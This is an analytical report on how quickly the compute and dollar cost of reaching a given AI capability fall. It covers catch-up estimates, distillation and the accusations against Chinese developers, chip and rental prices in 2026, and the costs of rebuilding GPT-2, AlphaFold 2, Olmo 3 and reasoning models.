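The test on Patel's website used only public datasets, so a newcomer could get most of the 12-fold gain by downloading them. Byrnes gives a similar example, nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving comes from better data (8×), cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×) and software tuning (2.5×). The data came from FineWeb-Edu, a free collection of educational web pages.

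The data behind leading models are much harder to obtain. Millidge describes developers paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and building replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb where they train models to do tasks. A published recipe can explain how to do this, but a newcomer still has to pay for the work, and falling chip prices don't reduce what experts charge.

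How much a developer gains from a published recipe therefore depends on the capability. For general knowledge and simple reasoning, public data seem to be enough to get most of the gain. For advanced mathematics or operating software, the lack of public data could be a serious obstacle, though a newcomer can avoid some of the expense by training on a stronger model's outputs.

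## Catching up by learning from existing models

Training on a stronger model's outputs helps a developer match an existing capability, but helps much less in going beyond it. Compute requirements can therefore fall at very different rates for developers who are catching up and those advancing the frontier.

Catch-up progress depends only on the least compute anyone has used to match an existing model, so researchers can calculate it directly from benchmark scores, release dates and compute estimates. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best model that a given amount of compute can produce. It is harder to measure because it depends on how well an old recipe would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with it at the time. Researchers usually estimate this by training small models with the old recipe and extrapolating, as in the retraining experiments described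 earlier.

Catch-up progress matters more to a firm or government that wants a known capability. Such a group knows that the goal is reachable, often has some idea of how the first developer got there, and can use existing models to produce training data. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Within months of its release, several other developers had built their own reasoning models, sometimes with several times less training compute.

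### Measuring catch-up directly

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and its index then averaged ten widely used benchmarks. Scher set thresholds every five points from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with successively less compute.

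Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line. The median slope was a 16× fall in compute per year. A weighted mean, calculated on the logarithms of the slopes, gave 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. He chose the weights by his own judgement and gave no weight to thresholds of 50 and above, which few models had reached.

The threshold of 45 has a large effect on the mean. Its line falls about 30,000-fold a year, and without it the same weights would give a mean of roughly 25×. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its ability; as Scher points out, nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. The median is much less sensitive to such cases, so it is probably the better guide.

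As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. Training compute fell 11-fold between the two, a rate of about 47× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests. The base versions, before the training that turned them into assistants, were about equally capable.

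Readers raised several objections when Scher published the analysis. One commenter argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as inefficient for their size, were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted mean was now 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that the mean had still changed a lot after dropping only two models.

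The same commenter considered the method unreliable because its slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but said most of the range was still above the 3× he had previously believed. In his own tests, removing a single model changed some slopes greatly. At the threshold of 10, where the line has only three models, removing one could cut the yearly fall from 70× to about 1.2×.

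Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, or to have had the questions in their training data. Scher agreed that both problems could exaggerate catch-up. Scher and the commenter disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher counted reasoning as a real improvement in method, while the commenter objected that it moves some of the cost from training to use, which this analysis doesn't count. Scher thinks the cost of use matters little for catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That argument is reasonable for an attack that someone needs to carry out only a few times, but weaker for work that takes a model days.

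Scher also pointed out that many closed models are missing because nobody has a good estimate of their compute. For example, o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, in which case the line at that level should be less steep. The commenter expected missing models to make the estimates too low more often than too high, and agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled from their sixfold estimate. That makes sense for measuring how well a recipe turns compute into capability. Scher argues that it makes less sense for measuring catch-up, since later developers will normally use whatever models already exist. Scher seems right if the question is who can reach a capability, but his figure then includes help from models that other companies paid to train, as well as better algorithms and data.

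Allowing for all this, Scher estimated that compute requirements fall 20-fold per year overall, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He took the price of using models as mild evidence for a lower rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5–10× a year. They attributed about 3× a year of this to better algorithms.

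### What happened to the forecast

Scher and the commenter each made a checkable forecast, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025. It took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 in Scher's data. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

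Nobody can score these forecasts exactly, because the index changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version the forecasters used ended in December 2025. The next version, 4.0, replaced three benchmarks with three others. VentureBeat reported that the top models had scored 73 on the old version but 50 or below on the new one, so at first no model reached 65. Later versions were harder still, so by September 2026 a score of 65 meant something very different from what either forecaster had in mind.

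A fairer test is whether a much cheaper model matched the same DeepSeek model on a common scale. On version 4.0 of the index, V3.2-Exp scored 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, which reprints the index data. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) lists a score of 42 for V3.2, a separate, later model. An old score of 65.9 fits V3.2 better, so the two models may be confused in Scher's data.

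The result is the same either way. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B, released in April 2026, scored 43.5 on version 4.0, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* (2026). It uses 3 billion parameters on each token, compared with 37 billion for the DeepSeek models. Alibaba does not appear to have disclosed how many tokens it trained on, but we can roughly estimate the training compute with the rule from the first section. If the model trained on as many tokens as V3.2-Exp, it would have taken about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the commenter's forecast. If it took as much compute as the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, it would have taken 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

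That suggests a five- to twelvefold fall in less than seven months. Both figures are within both forecasters' 80% intervals, and a model trained with even less compute may have come out before the deadline. Qwen3.6 would fall outside the commenter's interval only if it had been trained on more than 55 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's own capability index shows a similar result. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists a score of 144 for V3.2-Exp, and its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the same score for a slightly older Qwen model, which has 3 billion active parameters and was released in February 2026.

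But models with similar average scores can differ greatly. Qwen3.5 9B, another small model from early 2026, scored 32 on version 4.0, close to V3.2-Exp. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) found that it answered only 14.7% of a set of factual questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The model also wrote three times as much text during the tests as the largest model in its family.

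### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. A developer typically proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a student, usually a model that has already gone through pre-training.
2. Collect prompts that cover the skills the student should learn, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
3. Run the prompts through the teacher and save the answers, including the intermediate reasoning if the teacher shows it.
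4. Throw out bad answers, for instance by comparing results with known solutions or running the code.
5. Train the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pre-training.
6. Test the student and collect more examples where it does badly.

In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. If the teacher gives one word a 60% chance and another 35%, the student learns that both are reasonable, whereas the finished text contains only one of them. A developer who has the teacher's weights can always get these probabilities. A customer who uses the teacher over the internet often gets only text, which is still enough for the looser method of training on the teacher's output.

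Distillation saves compute because the teacher's developer has already done the search for good solutions. A reasoning model learns partly by attempting a problem many times and getting a reward when the answer is right, so a long attempt may yield a single piece of feedback. The student instead gets a complete worked solution and learns from every token in it.

DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model as the teacher for several Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI puts the training data at 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that data once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the price and chip assumptions in the first section, that would cost less than $1,000.

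But this figure leaves out the student's own pre-training, which Alibaba had already done. The table adds a rough estimate for that pre-training, assuming that Alibaba trained every size on the 18 trillion tokens it reports for the largest Qwen2.5 model. The figure for R1 is Epoch AI's estimate. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

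| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 8 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Counted this way, the 32-billion-parameter student took about as much compute as R1. The 14-billion-parameter student took less than half as much, but scored about 10 points lower than R1 on AIME and 12 points lower on GPQA. A group that downloads a pretrained student avoids nearly all of this compute, but one that has to pretrain its own model does not.

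### How much compute it saves

Ho compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary models that reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Ho found it suspicious that the saving varied so much between two tests, and looked for cases where a model kept its abilities across many areas.

There is little evidence of that kind. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

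These cases show different savings, one in training data and the other in parameters. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can bring a developer close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Copying a narrow ability can take much less compute than copying broad ones. This matters for safety because someone who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need a good all-round model.

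The saving shrinks when the student is very small. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, and on GPQA it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind, and OpenAI's mini models are often weaker at recalling facts.

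Distillation also does not replace all of the later training. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Ho cites, points out that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a model to learn from its own large-scale trial and error. A newcomer still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

Finally, a developer needs access to a model to learn from. A company can keep its strongest model private or limit it to selected customers, so that rivals have to learn from a weaker one. It cannot restrict an open-weight model in this way after release, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can use them to produce training data indefinitely. Restricting access can therefore slow the spread of capabilities that only closed models have, but not of those that open models already have.

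### American accusations against Chinese companies

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

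According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and cut costs by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The agencies advise American developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share information about them, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

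The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They add that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

The agencies base their conclusion about strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of how much the data improved the models. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

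Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much data as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, and Lambert thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company the agencies call Z.AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying outputs has not replaced their own research.

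Ho's estimate also suggests that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and a severalfold reduction in the compute needed would make up only part of that difference. Training the same model with and without outputs from American models would give a better answer, but only the Chinese companies could run that test on their own models.

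## Chip prices, rental prices and the cost in dollars

Better methods and distillation reduce the number of operations a developer needs, but the total cost also depends on the price of each operation. That price has fallen quickly for companies that buy the newest chips. Small developers mostly rent their chips, and the rents they pay rose in 2026.

### What a dollar of chips buys

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures, gave the same number in November.

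The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total amount that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (chip performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (chip price × units sold)

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bits prevents a switch to shorter numbers from counting as a hardware improvement. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarterly figures, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45% a year.

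Price performance improved in spurts because the price of a given chip falls slowly. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Most of the gain comes when buyers move to a new generation of chips. They had not yet done so by mid-2024, so price performance had grown by only 6% a year. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and the similar H200 accounted for about 70% of spending. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips accounted for 79%. The two main Blackwell models give 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and average price performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched.

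Twelve quarters with one big switch are weak evidence for a steady yearly rate, and the true uncertainty about the next few years is probably wider than the interval. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. It therefore provides about 37 times as much computing per dollar, which over nine years is also a gain of 49% a year.

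Firms that design their own chips get the cheapest computation. Epoch AI calculates that Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia H100, and that Amazon's Trainium2 gives 4.4 times as much. Nvidia's customers pay its large profit margin, whereas Google and Amazon pay only for manufacturing and their partners' smaller margins. The calculation uses these procurement costs, so it overstates the two chips' value to outsiders, such as a startup that rents a TPU and pays Google's margin as well.

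This cheap supply is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's main partner on the chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, which may pass on some of the saving.

### Rents in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips became available. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips to or from others. It also sells price data and helps AI companies find chips, but other sources confirm that the market was tight.

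SemiAnalysis describes several causes that reinforced one another. Demand jumped as image and video generators spread and people began using AI agents for long tasks, often running several at once. Memory chips also became scarce, and contract prices for two common types headed towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. As a result, some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres just when customers wanted more capacity. Large AI developers renewed their contracts on old H100s, so those chips never came back onto the market.

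By March, customers who could afford to rent chips often couldn't find any available. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Advertised prices barely reflected the shortage, because cloud companies tend to keep their listed prices unchanged for months and let the chips sell out. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that its broad H100 index fell slightly between October and March, from $2.84 to $2.80.

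There is no directly comparable figure for one-year contracts in late 2026, but other measures suggest that H100 rents were still high.

| Date | Type of price | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contract | $2.70–3.40 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.45–1.95 |
| April 2026 | One-year contract | $2.10–2.70 |
| October 2025 | On demand | $2.20–3.00 |
| October 2026 | Completed rentals at specialist clouds | $2.74 |
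| October 2026 | On demand, advertised (median) | $3.53 |

The two prices for October 2026 come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised median was well above SemiAnalysis' on-demand range for a year earlier, though the two samples include different providers. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reported that the cloud company Nebius would raise its pay-as-you-go prices on 1 October, its second increase in three months.

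Rental prices moved a lot from month to month. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the trading platform Ornn listed H100s at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. 정 attributes the rise to companies that turned to older chips because they couldn't get enough of the newer ones.

The shortage may have started to ease in November. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some startups had rented too much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh also expected American restrictions on Chinese companies to free up more capacity. However, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported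 that H100 and H200 rents still rose in the last week of November, so the shortage had not clearly eased for the older chips that small developers often use.

Renters also gained little over the longer period. The midpoint of the one-year range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $2.40 in April 2026, so a dollar spent renting H100s bought only about 8% more computation each year. Renters who moved to newer chips may have done better, if they could find any available.

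Rents can rise while chips improve because the cost of making a chip only roughly limits how low its rent can fall. At $2.35 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $20,600, while buying the card cost $26,000 in 2025. The owner also pays for the rest of the server, the building and the electricity, but keeps most of the increase in rent when chips are scarce. A company that bought its chips before the shortage doesn't pay that increase.

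### The bill for one training run

Consider a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s that achieve 40% of their rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. It takes about 7 million chip-hours:

10²⁵ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 7 million hours

At $1.70 an hour the run costs about $12 million, and at $2.35 it costs over $16 million. That 38% rise cancels about three and a half months of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that pace, a developer who waited from October to March for better methods would have saved a little money, but much less than if the hourly price had stayed at $1.70.

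Both prices are for one-year contracts, which suit a training run badly. With a one-year contract for 7 million chip-hours, a developer would rent about 800 chips and wait the full year for the model. SemiAnalysis' prices also assume that the customer pays 25% in advance, or around $4 million here. Finishing in a month would take nearly 10,000 chips. Renting them on demand at October's median advertised price would cost about $25 million, and few providers could supply that many chips at once. A large company avoids the problem because it has other work for the chips when the run ends.

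### Combining the two trends

Suppose that training a model with some capability costs $100 million today, and that all of this is the cost of compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year and price performance by a factor of p, the cost after t years is

cost = $100 million ÷ (e × p)^t

The time until the cost reaches $1 million is therefore ln(100) ÷ ln(e × p). The table gives this time for three of the efficiency rates discussed earlier. The middle column uses the 8% yearly gain that H100 renters got from 2023 to 2026.

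| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips improve 49% a year | Rented H100s, 8% a year | Flat chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.2 years | 6.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 3.1 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Chip prices matter most if algorithms improve slowly. If efficiency doubles each year, flat chip prices delay the $1 million model by almost two and a half years, but if it improves 10× a year, the delay is less than four months. At Scher's catch-up rate of 20× a year, the wait is about 1.4 years with improving chips and 1.5 with flat prices.

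Uncertainty about efficiency also matters far more than uncertainty about chips. With a 3× efficiency gain, the estimated time varies by only about five months across Epoch AI's interval for price performance, from 3.3 years to 2.9. Raising the efficiency gain from 2× to 10× shortens it by two and a half years. Even a long chip shortage would therefore slow the spread of a capability less than efficiency gains at the low end of the estimates would.

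These times are probably too short for the last part of the fall in cost. Efficiency gains may be smaller for smaller training runs, and the cost of data and engineers may not fall. If $5 million of the original $100 million pays for expert-written examples and salaries, and that amount doesn't fall, the total cannot drop below $5 million. With a 3× efficiency gain and improving chips, compute would cost less than data and salaries after about two years.

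### The price of running a model

People who want a capability can also pay to use a model that someone else has trained. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues measured how the price of a fixed level of performance changed between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, then fitted an equation:

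log(price) = a + b × score + c × date

The score is on a transformed scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and c is the yearly change in price for a constant score. Counting every token matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still cost more per answer. Counting them all partly explains why the estimates are far below those of Cottier and colleagues, who used prices per token and found that they fell by between 10× and 1,000× a year.

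For models that offered the best score for their price at release, the price fell 5.3× a year on GPQA-Diamond science questions (90% interval 2.4× to 11.5×) and 11.7× a year on mock AIME mathematics problems (5.3× to 25.9×). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 4.7× a year, but it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes a rise in price.

How fast the price falls also depends on how good the model has to be. Among models in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band. The price of using a new capability therefore seems to fall quickly at first, while the price of easier tasks falls slowly.

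Some of the fall in prices comes from competition, which can lead companies to cut their profit margins without using any less compute. To separate out this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any cloud company can offer, so their prices should be close to the cost of running them. Those prices fell about 4.6× a year on science and 4.7× on mathematics. The gap between 4.7× and 11.7× on mathematics suggests that sellers of closed models were cutting margins as well as costs, though the intervals overlap.

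They got their figure of 3× a year for better algorithms by removing a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs from these open-model rates. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% hardly changes the result, since 4.6 ÷ 1.49 is 3.1.

Competition became a more important cause of falling token prices in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes that year's plunge to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which cut prices even as chip rents rose. Those cuts help customers but don't lower the cost of training a model. There was also technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the rated computing power of its chips grew 2.6×.

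Gundlach and colleagues found that, despite the lower prices, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant and the cost of GPQA-Diamond rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars, a serious expense for a small university group that wants to compare several.

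## What smaller groups have built from published recipes

Several groups with far less money than the original developers have rebuilt well-known models, and their spending shows how much of the original cost a recipe saves. The quoted prices are easy to misread because most cover one successful run, and some cover only fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that someone else has already trained.

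### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has since trained several models from scratch that match GPT-2, using free software on a rented server with eight chips.

| Date | Software | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | llm.c | 24 hours | $672 |
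| October 2025 | nanochat | 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The first figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, the second from Willison, in *nanochat*, and the third from a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Karpathy (2025) keeps a leaderboard in *nanochat* that includes the $48 run. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists the latest record, which would cost about $40 at the same server price of $24 an hour. The cost has fallen roughly 1,000-fold in seven years, or 2.7× a year.

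The nanochat runs all use newer data and training methods instead of OpenAI's recipe to reach GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. They therefore show the cost of matching GPT-2's performance, not of reproducing the model itself. The biggest single improvement on the leaderboard since January came from switching to a free Nvidia dataset, which cut the time needed to reach that score from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

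Gundlach breaks down the fall in cost to $672. Chips gave about ten times as much computation per dollar as in 2019, and Karpathy's run needed about a third of the operations. The remaining factor of a little over two probably came from keeping the chips busier, but its size is very uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2's training made over its data.

The $40 also excludes the trial runs that produced the recipe, many of which volunteers ran for the NanoGPT speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives an idea of what such trials cost. The company's AI agents searched for better settings on one track of the competition, where the aim is to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.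 At $3 an hour, that would cost $42,000, almost as much as training the original GPT-2. Prime Intellect's real cost was lower because it used otherwise idle chips. Anyone can now download the improved settings for free.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until July 2021. David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a rival, RoseTTAFold, on the same day.

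The group had only an outline of DeepMind's design to work from. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind had described five features at the contest, such as passing information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of distances within it. The group tried many ways to combine these features, then added its own, a third track that works on the three-dimensional structure throughout.

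RoseTTAFold's final training run took four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. But RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80 against AlphaFold 2's 90 on a measure of how closely predicted structures match real ones. Baek and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from their hardware, which had too little memory to train on large proteins whole.

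The $86,000 doesn't include the cost of designs the group tried and dropped. The group was already one of the best in the field, having finished second at CASP14, and it still needed seven months to work from an outline. A less experienced team might have made no progress.

DeepMind's later release made a much closer copy possible, although it left out the training code and data, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. The OpenFold project wrote its own training code and ran it on 44 Nvidia A100 chips. *OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold scored 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6 on 90 protein domains from the next contest, a difference well within the margin of error.

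OpenFold still relied on DeepMind's weights for one stage of the AlphaFold 2 recipe. In that stage, a partly trained model predicts structures for hundreds of thousands of other proteins, and those predictions become extra training examples. The OpenFold team used DeepMind's weights because training their own model for this stage would have cost too much.

The model also needs a table of related sequences from other organisms for each protein, and producing these tables took millions of processor-hours, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*. The OpenFold project published its tables, so later groups can skip that work, but they still need chips to train the model. In *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures*, an academic team had the whole OpenFold recipe but could not get as many chips as OpenFold had used,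 so it fine-tuned the existing weights on four A100s for about 12 days.

### Olmo 3

The most complete recipe for a fairly large language model comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. With Olmo 3, it released the training data, code, logs and saved copies of the model from every stage. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main stage, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule from the first section. Its reasoning version scores 96% on MATH, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, but scores ten points lower than Qwen 3 on GPQA.

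*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days with 1,024 H100s at $2 an hour each. This figure is more complete than most because it includes crashes, evaluations and repeated post-training runs. But it excludes Ai2's earlier work developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also excludes a further 21 days on 224 chips, about $226,000 at the same price, that produced the improved version with the scores above.

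*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the whole Olmo 3 family took 8.34 million H100-hours, of which the final runs used only 1.49 million. The other 82% went on failed runs, searches for good settings and comparisons of data. At $2 an hour, the H100 time would cost almost $17 million. Generating synthetic training data took another 4.9 million hours on slower AMD chips.

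Experiments used 68.5% of the chip-hours for pre-training and more than 90% for every stage of post-training, where the final runs are short and developers have many methods to compare. Morrison and colleagues had put the share at about half for Ai2's earlier models, in a count that concentrated on pre-training. They expect the share to keep rising as developers add stages, because each stage has its own settings to tune.

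Ai2 already had a complete recipe for its previous model, Olmo 2, and the people who wrote it. It kept the architecture and most of the settings nearly the same, but still spent more than four hours on experiments for every hour of final training because it wanted a better model, with new data and a reasoning version.

A group that only wanted to repeat Olmo 3 could skip nearly all of that and pay close to $3 million. Its final run would be no cheaper than Ai2's, however, because an exact copy needs the same 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

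### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing how to train it, but rivals still followed within months. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks from the announcement, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. It took perhaps a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the estimate for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure covers only the final run for V3, the model that R1 started from. If the reasoning stage took a fifth of R1's total compute at the same price per operation, the final runs together cost about $7 million. They probably cost more, because chips tend to sit idle more during reasoning training. The $7 million also excludes DeepSeek's spending on experiments and staff.

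R1 and RoseTTAFold suggest that a strong team doesn't need a full recipe. In both cases, it was enough to know that the result was possible and roughly what kind of method had produced it. Keeping a recipe secret therefore does little to stop the most capable teams from reproducing the result, though it probably does more to stop everyone else.

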